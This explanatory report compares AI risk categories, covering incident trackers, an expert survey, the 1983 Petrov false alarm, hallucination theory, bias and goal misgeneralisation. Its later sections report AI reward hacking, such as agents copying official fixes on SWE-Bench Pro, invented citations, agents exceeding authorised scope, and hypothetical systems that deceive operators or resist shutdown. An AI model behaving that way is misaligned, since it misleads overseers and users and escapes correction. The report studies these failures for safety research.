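These counts are a weak guide to how often incidents happen. Reporting is voluntary, so the counts favour incidents that people notice and think worth reporting. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has spot-checked the model's classifications but has not finished validating them systematically, and it calls the patterns indicative. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's developers, told TIME that trends are hard to see because the underlying database combines technologies as different as chatbots and autonomous vehicles.

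Some uncertainty would remain even with better software. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents by people who edit such reports, concluded that some doubt about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable. An editor often has only a news story, which may show that a system gave a wrong answer but not why.

Some harms also don't occur as discrete incidents. The tracker's socioeconomic and environmental domain never received more than three reports in a year, but few people would conclude that AI barely affects jobs or energy use. Loss of control would be a very conspicuous incident, but it hasn't happened, so it adds nothing to the count. The published series also ends before the agent incidents of 2026. Incident data can show that reliability failures are common, which few people dispute, but not that loss of control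 is improbable.

### What experts expect

Where there are no records, researchers can ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about all 24 sub-domains of the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

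For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no extra precautions, and then that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

Assuming no extra precautions, the experts rated the severity of false or misleading information at 3.44 out of 5 on average, the fifth-highest of the 24 risks. They gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. The sub-domain is broader than hallucination, but it would include the legal brief because it concerns falsehoods that systems inadvertently generate or spread.

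AI systems pursuing their own goals did not make the top five, but experts gave that risk roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 9% with pragmatic efforts. False information therefore ranks at least as high on average, while misaligned systems have the higher estimated chance of catastrophe. That difference in the chance of catastrophe may not be real, because the 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 17%, and different groups of experts rated the two risks.

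The scoring method helps explain how the two rankings can diverge. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the average counts negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5, and weights each level by its probability. Each level adds only one point, even though the harm is much greater. For financial loss, minor harm starts at $10,000, substantial harm at $1 million, severe harm at $100 million and catastrophic harm at $100 billion, so each step multiplies the threshold by at least a hundred.

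Of the two invented risks, the everyday failure costs about $500 million over five years. If experts were sure of this, it would count as severe and score 4. The rare failure has about a 0.5% chance of happening in five years and otherwise costs nothing, so it would score 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 5 = 1.02. The two scores are near opposite ends of the scale, even though the expected losses are identical. A high average is mainly a sign that experts feel fairly sure of substantial harm, and a much weaker sign of how bad the harm could get.

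The chance of catastrophe seems a better measure for that purpose, but "catastrophic" covers outcomes as different as a total loss of $100 billion, a million deaths, a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world and an existential threat to humanity. An expert rating false information may have pictured many small losses adding up to $100 billion, while one rating misaligned goals may have pictured the end of human control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level, and that the examples for each level may not be equally bad. The scale also doesn't measure reversibility separately, so the last two rows of the table of test cases could receive the same score for very different reasons.

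The sample probably over-represents concerned experts. Some experts nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and specialists in a risk may be especially worried about it. Earlier forecasting research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe far more strictly, as around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The definitions differ too much for these estimates to refute the 17%, but the estimates are a reason not to read it as a measured frequency.

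The experts also disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and misaligned goals were among the risks for which they had no data on past frequency. One expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned system to mount a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Others thought the risk implausible with current designs. Another expected many narrow agents with slightly wrong goals to do moderate economic damage together. Misalignment could then be common and do fairly little damage, like the everyday failure in the invented example.

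### The 1983 false alarm

Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including lack of capability or robustness, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One expert thought poor performance could be catastrophic if critical infrastructure or defence systems relied on fragile AI components with no backup. Something close to this has already happened with simpler technology.

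On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system for detecting nuclear attacks reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought a genuine first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the warnings to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

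This was a fairly ordinary reliability failure. The image classifier among the test cases also goes wrong when the light changes. The satellite system was not AI in the modern sense, but people might now use AI for its job of identifying what its sensors detected. It had no goals that conflicted with its makers', and it remained under human control throughout. It was dangerous because it was part of a chain of command that led to nuclear weapons, and people had only minutes to check its output.

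It's uncertain how close the world came to war, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and officers above him might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But the case still shows that a system can threaten a catastrophe without being out of control. It also shows a further weakness in harm-based statistics. The alarm killed nobody because Petrov doubted it, so an incident tracker that rated only the resulting harm would probably list it as negligible.

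The same case supports the broad heading less than it may seem to. Reliability failures and loss of control can both end in disaster, but so can biological weapons and wars, and the International Report puts the risks of AI-assisted weapons under malicious use. Potential severity therefore doesn't distinguish malfunctions from other risks. The false alarm shows that policymakers need to ask where a system is in use and who can overrule it, whatever the type of failure.

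### When smaller harms accumulate

In Petrov's case, a single error could have had enormous consequences. Lesser failures could also become catastrophic by accumulating, according to Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who belonged to the writing group for the 2026 International Report. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive risk leads to an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, none of which would threaten humanity alone.

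The disruptions she considers include manipulation, insecure systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. In her account, these weaken the institutions that normally help a society recover, so a later shock that it would otherwise have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. For example, people who no longer trust any source of information may ignore emergency instructions during a large cyberattack, and a government that has lost its legitimacy may be unable to organise repairs.

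Kasirzadeh's argument goes further than saying that small losses add up to a large one. It depends on the harms making one another worse and weakening people's ability to correct mistakes. If that happens, adding up the harm from each incident will understate the danger. But a billion false citations might do a great deal of damage without bringing civilisation any closer to collapse, as long as courts and publishers kept correcting them.

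There is some reason to think people don't always notice. One expert in the Delphi study feared overreliance on AI because it grows silently, reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions have adapted to it. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that their severity levels are easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, so their survey may underrate this kind of harm. But a theory in which collapse comes only after a long decline is difficult to test, and societies have lived through plenty of misinformation and economic upheaval without collapsing. The argument makes it unsafe to assume that small failures will always have small consequences, but it falls well short of showing that they are likely to end in catastrophe.

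An accumulative disaster also doesn't fit the malfunction category very well. False output and bias can damage trust, but surveillance and manipulation are often deliberate uses of working systems. Such a disaster would probably involve all three of the International Report's main categories.

### Competing for attention

The dispute over putting both kinds of risk in one category is partly about attention and money. People on opposite sides think a broad category draws them away from the risks they care about most.

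Some worry that grouping common faults with extreme ones dilutes concern about the extreme ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has promoted the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism". He and others thought "AI safety" and "alignment" had been stretched to cover offensive or inaccurate chatbots, and they wanted a term that couldn't be. In the invented example, a company could do something similar by reporting a 50% cut in its failures without mentioning that the $100 billion risk remained. A government could make a similar mistake if it funded work on "malfunctions" and spent all the money on better citations.

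The opposite worry is that speculative disasters draw attention away from present harm. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because humanity might lose control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and systems that reproduce oppression. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues similarly chose unequal performance across groups as a top concern because biased systems already influence court decisions and medical care.

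Both groups can find support in the International Report. Its 2026 edition devotes about eight pages to loss of control and five to reliability, even though reported incidents overwhelmingly involve reliability, so common faults have hardly crowded out the extreme risk. That edition also dropped bias as a topic, which fits the complaint about present harms better.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern for one AI risk reduces concern for another in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against a simple version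 of the second complaint. It is less informative about research grants or regulators' time, because money and hours spent on one problem are unavailable for another.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for keeping the field broad. They object to treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk because doing so may make researchers who care about safety for other reasons feel excluded, give the public a false idea of the work, and lead people who doubt the existential predictions to resist safety measures altogether. Their systematic review, mostly of peer-reviewed papers, found a great deal of research on practical problems in current systems, such as making models resist adversarial inputs and understanding how they reach their outputs. They see this research as continuing the safety work that engineers have long done on other technologies.

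The political part of this argument is persuasive. Someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction may still support independent testing because of the health tool, and that testing could be useful for both problems. The literature review shows only that many people work on ordinary safety problems, not how much of the effort should go to them. Much work on extreme risks also appears in preprints and online essays, so a review that relies mainly on journals and conferences may undercount it.

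A government could fund work on frequent failures and on rare, irreversible ones through a single institute, and require it to report its spending on each separately. This would address much of the worry about dilution while keeping a place in the field for the researchers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want to include.

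## How false output, bias, brittleness and misaligned goals arise

Failures of very different severity can share a cause. If invented citations and uncontrollable systems arose in the same way, research on the common failure might help prevent the rare one, and a government would have a good reason to fund research on both together. Otherwise, grouping them under one heading would give researchers little help in deciding where to look.

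### Why language models invent facts

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions helpfully, often by rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade models. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They later published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

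One might expect a model that has read only true statements to produce only true statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that it generally won't. Their proof compares two tasks: producing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a sorter by accepting the statements whose probability is above some threshold and rejecting the rest. A model that rarely produced errors, and whose probabilities matched its training text, would make a good sorter. Where no sorter can do well, such a model must therefore produce errors. The exact relationship is:

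error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The sorting error rate is how often the sorter is wrong on a test set that is half valid statements and half randomly picked errors. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly produce, and the threshold for accepting a statement is a probability of 1/E. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

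If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model has no information to separate the correct date from the 364 wrong ones. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the correct one. The sorter therefore classifies all the errors correctly but misclassifies all the valid statements, for a sorting error rate of 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model guessing among 365 dates is wrong.

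A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. Its output would then look nothing like the documents it learned from, so δ would be large and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it rewards a model for matching those documents. Hallucinations are therefore expected in a well-calibrated base model, but they aren't inevitable in every AI system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise say it doesn't know.

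Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model should get such facts wrong. Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the things that appear in it exactly once. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen at all. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the researchers show that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear over and over in training data.

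The full theorem also subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. With a million examples, the correction is about 12 percentage points, which would reduce the guaranteed 20% to about 8%. With a billion examples, it is about half a point.

This explanation fits birthdays better than it fits the legal brief. Published works are usually mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once. But invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same is probably true of court cases, since lawyers and judges cite important precedents repeatedly.

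A poor model can also fail when all the information is present. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. A related model that spells the word out step by step answers correctly.

The theory also depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as a statement that belonged to the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model that had learned from Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced something that wasn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer version separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes error-free training data. Real training data contain many falsehoods, which models may copy, so real error rates could be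 higher than the theory requires.

### How grading rewards guesses

Post-training removes many of these errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, others survive because of how developers score models on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them. Most of the benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing is therefore the better strategy however unsure the model is, as it is for a student in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

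The argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess is sometimes right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that in tests with open answers, guessing helps only if the model has some clue. It also describes the case where developers use a benchmark as a training signal and give no reward to any response that lacks the right number. Training then rewards guessing directly, whereas a leaderboard usually encourages it only by influencing which models and methods developers choose.

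Examiners could change the incentive by deducting points for errors. Suppose they want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some level *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

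| Confidence in the answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at this level as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) The same reasoning works for any threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% confident.

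Test results show how scoring by accuracy alone can reward guessing. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple fix on four leading models, having each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors with the fix, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When scoring subtracted one point per error, the fix raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. A company that advertises its models' accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the fix out.

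The same experiment suggests that incentives aren't the whole explanation. In some versions, the researchers told the models in each question that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of three or nine points per error. The models abstained more when abstaining earned more. But without the fix, all four still scored below zero on the equivalent penalty scale, so they would have done better by never answering. Training may have made guessing a habit, or the models may lack the ability to judge how likely they are to be right.

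### Two sources of bias

A biased system may have learned from data that represent some groups poorly, or it may predict the wrong thing for everyone.

Unrepresentative data cause bias because training usually reduces the average error. Suppose 95% of the people in a dataset belong to one group and 5% to another, and a system is wrong about 2% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one. Its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, so a developer who looks only at the average will see a system that is nearly 97% accurate. Improving accuracy on the smaller group also reduces the average error only slightly, and training may not be able to do it with so few examples. More data about that group would probably help.

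American health systems use programs to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which its designers used as a stand-in for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Sick people who rarely saw a doctor had low costs, so the program gave them low scores. More data wouldn't have fixed this, because the program would still have been predicting cost instead of illness.

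Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial disparity in a tool that affected millions of people and was used to select patients for extra help. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet the tool was good at the task its designers had set, which was to predict costs. According to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, it predicted them accurately for Black and white patients alike. A larger dataset would only have improved those predictions.

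According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, collecting more data can correct bias that comes from the data, but bias that comes from a program's assumptions requires an audit. "Bias" therefore covers both a shortage of information and a mistaken objective.

### When the inputs change

A classifier learns whatever features of its training images predict the labels, and some of those features are useful only in the conditions under which the images were taken. Suppose a farmer trains a classifier to identify ripe tomatoes, using photographs all taken under the same white lamps. A certain shade of red in the image will predict ripeness almost perfectly. In reddish evening light, a half-ripe tomato may produce the same shade, and the classifier will label it ripe. The colour of the fruit and the colour in the photograph always varied together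 in training, so the data couldn't show which one indicated ripeness.

An ordinary test may not reveal the problem, because developers often test on pictures set aside from their original collection, and the classifier will do well on these for the same reason it did well in training.

Language models face a version of this when a prompt differs greatly from their training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be unusual and may lead some models to answer wrongly. They treat such inputs as one of several contributors to hallucination, and say it can be hard to tell which one is responsible. They suspect the letter-counting errors come more from a poor model than from unfamiliar questions.

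The tomato classifier can fail only by giving a wrong label. When its inputs change, a system that takes actions may stop doing anything useful, or it may keep pursuing the wrong goal skilfully.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers distinguish two ways a system can come to pursue the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, people reward the wrong thing, so a system that does exactly what they reward fails to do what they want. Reward hacking is a common result. In goal misgeneralisation, people reward the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training.

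Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the second kind of failure in a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The coin was always at the far right of the level and was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any.

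The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Either rule would have earned full reward in training, and going right was probably easier to learn.

An agent's success rate can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the agent with standard training did so only 3.6 percentage points more often. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

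When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent that had seen coins throughout the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that it may be hard to say what the right goal was. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training gave no sign of which mattered. In another maze, an agent earned points by opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining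 chests, although keys had only ever been useful for opening chests and the spare ones were worthless.

According to the researchers, this kind of failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that work elsewhere, and some substitute goal must match the intended one in training but differ from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet in complicated environments, so a correct reward doesn't guarantee a correct goal. The experiments show that the failure can happen, but the agents were small and played simple games, so the results are little evidence of how often it happens in large language models.

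### Competence failures and goal failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in a post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls a system aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. If an assistant mistakenly thinks someone prefers apples to oranges and buys them apples, Christiano still considers it aligned, because it is trying to give them what they want. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment" and contrasted an aligned system with one that works at cross purposes to humanity.

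Christiano accepts that it is reasonable to define alignment broadly enough to include mistakes. He prefers a narrower definition because he thinks many of the extra problems are much less urgent and probably call for totally different techniques. This is a direct argument against a category as broad as malfunctions, and he made it six years before the International Report's first edition.

His definition is hard to apply because nobody can easily observe what a system is trying to do. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that relies only on behaviour. They compare how probable an agent's actions in new conditions would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed routine with no goal. When an agent earns little reward, it has the wrong goal if its actions better fit the pursuit of a goal, and its abilities have failed if they better fit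 a fixed routine. They did this calculation in a simple grid world. It would be very hard to do for a chatbot, because someone would first have to specify how probable each response is for every goal the chatbot might have.

The two approaches can give different answers. The apple buyer skilfully obtained the wrong fruit, so a test based on that trip alone could classify it as having the wrong goal, while Christiano counts it as aligned but mistaken. Telling the assistant that its owner wanted oranges is a way to find out which is right. It will buy oranges next time if it was trying to please its owner, but not if it was pursuing apples. A competence failure and a goal failure can therefore look the same until someone tries to correct the system.

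This matters for safety because the two kinds of failure carry different risks. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas a failure of ability risks only accidents through incompetence. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but "only" is too reassuring, since accidents through incompetence include the false alarm of 1983.

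### The five test cases

The distinction sorts some of the test cases more easily than others.

| Case | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | Mainly competence, perhaps partly goal | The model had no suitable precedent to offer, but it could have abstained |
| Health tool | Goal, though the designers chose it | It predicted cost well and medical need badly |
| Image classifier | Competence | It stopped labelling pictures correctly |
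| Overreaching agent | Goal, unless it misunderstood its limits | It completed the task by means it had no permission to use |
| Unrecoverable system | Usually goal, with a great deal of competence | It would have to act effectively against attempts to stop it |

The health tool takes in a patient's records and produces a number. It doesn't try to do anything, so Christiano's definition hardly applies to it. But if a hospital rewarded an AI agent for finding expensive patients and let it decide whom to treat, the same mistaken target would become the agent's goal.

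The overreaching agent could belong on either side. It may have opened an off-limits folder because it didn't understand the limit, which would be a mistake like the apple buyer's. Or it may have understood the limit and opened the folder anyway because that was the quickest way to finish, putting the task ahead of what its user wanted. The logs might show the same actions in both cases.

The legal brief is the most contested example. People agree that a model that can't find a real precedent lacks knowledge, which is a competence failure, but they disagree about why it invents one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the idea that post-training teaches models to produce answers that look well sourced, because graders who don't check citations reward false ones as readily as real ones. Naboulsi, who works for the technology company Sparq, put 900 questions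 about law, medicine and other academic subjects to twelve versions of openly available models, including both base and post-trained versions.

When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the models with post-training. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the share only to 45%, so longer answers can't explain the whole rise. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents is also asking for citations, the kind of request that led to the most fabrication in these models. The three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but they rarely cited anything, and a fourth that Naboulsi tested later fabricated more.

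Other results count against the idea that fake citations are reward hacking. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, post-training did not increase fabrication most for questions about obscure but real works, where a model is unlikely to remember the answer but could honestly say so. Most of the increase was also present after the first step of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and usually has no reward to hack. A model that has learned to follow instructions may produce two sources simply because it was told to cite two. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking, which seems right. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

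### Which failures have the same cause

False output, bias, brittleness and misaligned goals share a few causes, each of which contributes to several of these problems.

| Cause | Everyday failures | Failures of goals |
|---|---|---|
| The training data lack the information | Invented birthdays; errors about groups with little data | Mistakes about what someone wants, which Christiano doesn't call misalignment |
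| The objective rewards the wrong thing | The health tool's bias; benchmarks that reward guessing | Goal misspecification, including reward hacking |
| The objective is right, but more than one rule satisfies it in training | The image classifier in new lighting | Goal misgeneralisation, as in the coin experiment |

Defenders of the broad heading can cite the second row. The designers of the health tool wanted to find sick patients but optimised for cost. Benchmark designers want reliable models but count correct answers. A developer whose agent hacks its reward has measured something close, but not identical, to the intended result. In each case, people chose a measure that usually tracks their goal, and a system did well on the measure without doing what they wanted. Many researchers blame this mismatch for misaligned goals.

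An attempt to fix one kind of failure can also produce the other. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to hallucinate less by penalising wrong answers, with a second language model grading each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. This encouraged vague responses, because the grader could count them as correct if they happened to include the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The model escaped the penalty without becoming more honest, so a remedy for false output had led to reward hacking. To address this, the researchers used a fixed rule to detect abstentions.

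Reward hacking may also lead to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a large model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat at. The model went on to misbehave in situations very different from those tasks, yet it scored as well as before on many standard alignment tests. If this result holds up, a fault in how ordinary tasks are scored can affect a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks. But Qi and colleagues chose the tasks because they were easy to exploit, and the experiment didn't involve citations, so it doesn't show that benchmarks that reward guessing have the same effect.

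Brittleness most closely resembles the failure in the third row. The tomato classifier and the coin agent both learned a rule that worked perfectly in training and failed when two things that had always occurred together no longer did. Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance. They studied agents because abilities and goals are easier to separate in a system that acts, whereas it is hard to say whether a classifier that relies on the wrong shade of red lacks an ability or has the wrong goal.

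The third row also shows that misalignment does not always come from a badly written objective. The coin agent's reward was correct, so a developer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. But someone who read the health tool's specification could have seen that the tool predicted cost. A wrong goal that a system has learned may become visible only when someone tests the system in the right conditions.

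### From a wrong objective to loss of control

These shared causes make it harder to dismiss misaligned goals as science fiction on the grounds that only a very careless developer would give a powerful system the wrong objective. Health systems across the United States used a tool with the wrong objective on millions of patients, and most leading benchmarks still reward guesses that hardly anyone wants. Both mistakes were easy to understand once someone had pointed them out. There is little reason to expect developers to avoid all such mistakes in more capable systems, and the coin experiment suggests that avoiding them might not be enough.

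A wrong objective is not enough for loss of control, which also requires great capability, a tendency to use that capability against oversight, and the opportunity to do harm. The health tool had none of these. A hospital could change the tool's target or stop using it, and the tool could not prevent either. If its designers had made it ten times better at its task, it would have predicted costs more accurately and been just as easy to switch off.

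The coin agent comes closer to loss of control because it kept pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions. But it could only move a character through a game and had no way to affect the people running the experiment.

Langosco and colleagues believe that the gap could close as systems become more capable. A system that competently pursues almost any goal might try to gain power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, because these would help it achieve many goals. Besides a wrong objective, the system would need the ability to plan well ahead and anticipate what its operators are likely to do, and a goal that extra time or resources would help it achieve. A program that scores patients one at a time needs none of this. Someone can therefore accept that biased tools and misaligned agents often have the same cause and still think loss of control is very unlikely.

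False output caused by missing information has even less in common with misaligned goals. When a model invents a birthday because the date was never in its training data, supplying the date fixes the error. Giving more facts to a system that works against its operators wouldn't improve its goal and might make the system harder to stop.

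## Whether the failures rise and fall together as models improve

If false output, bias, brittleness and misaligned goals share causes, progress on one should carry over to the others. For example, training a model to stop inventing citations might also make it cheat less on tests. The rates of these failures should therefore rise and fall roughly together over successive models. Researchers have now measured several of the failures in enough models to check whether they do.

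Trends alone can't show whether failures share a cause. Two failures may decline together only because more capable models make fewer mistakes of every kind. They may also diverge despite sharing a cause. Sugar contributes to both tooth decay and obesity, for example, but fluoride toothpaste reduces only tooth decay. A stronger test is to change a model's training in a way that directly affects one failure and see whether the others change too.

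*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on around half of the benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, closely tracked capability. Scores on bias tests tracked it only weakly, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) tended to be worse in more capable models. The failures therefore didn't follow a single trend in the models tested, which are now old.

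### Guessing and cheating in successive models

A direct comparison needs results on both kinds of failure for the same models. For false output, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests each model on factual questions from several fields. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1, and declining to answer scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it didn't get right.

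In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five benchmarks for reward hacking. Language-model judges read the record of each attempt and confirmed reward hacking only if they found a specific exploit, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software, many agents looked up the official fix in the project's version history.

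Three Anthropic models, in order of release, allow a rough comparison.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with confirmed reward hacking | 24% | 73% | 11% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | About 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Hallucination rate | 36% | About 60% or more | About 70% |

The factual figures for Opus 4.7 come from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a blog post that compiled them second-hand, so they are less reliable. The other two hallucination rates follow from published scores. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and scored 43 overall, so it must have got about 24% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 33% that it got wrong, or about 70%. Fable 5 got 65% right but wasn't in the top three overall, which puts its rate at about 60% or more.

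Reward hacking, hallucination and factual knowledge show no clear common trend. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1, reward hacking fell by about half while the hallucination rate roughly doubled. Factual knowledge grew throughout, but reward hacking first tripled and then fell sharply.

OpenAI's models show an even larger swing in reward hacking. Luo and colleagues confirmed it on 2% of matched tasks for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Astra scored 44 on the factual test, only one point more than Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 54, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports the company's results on its own test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

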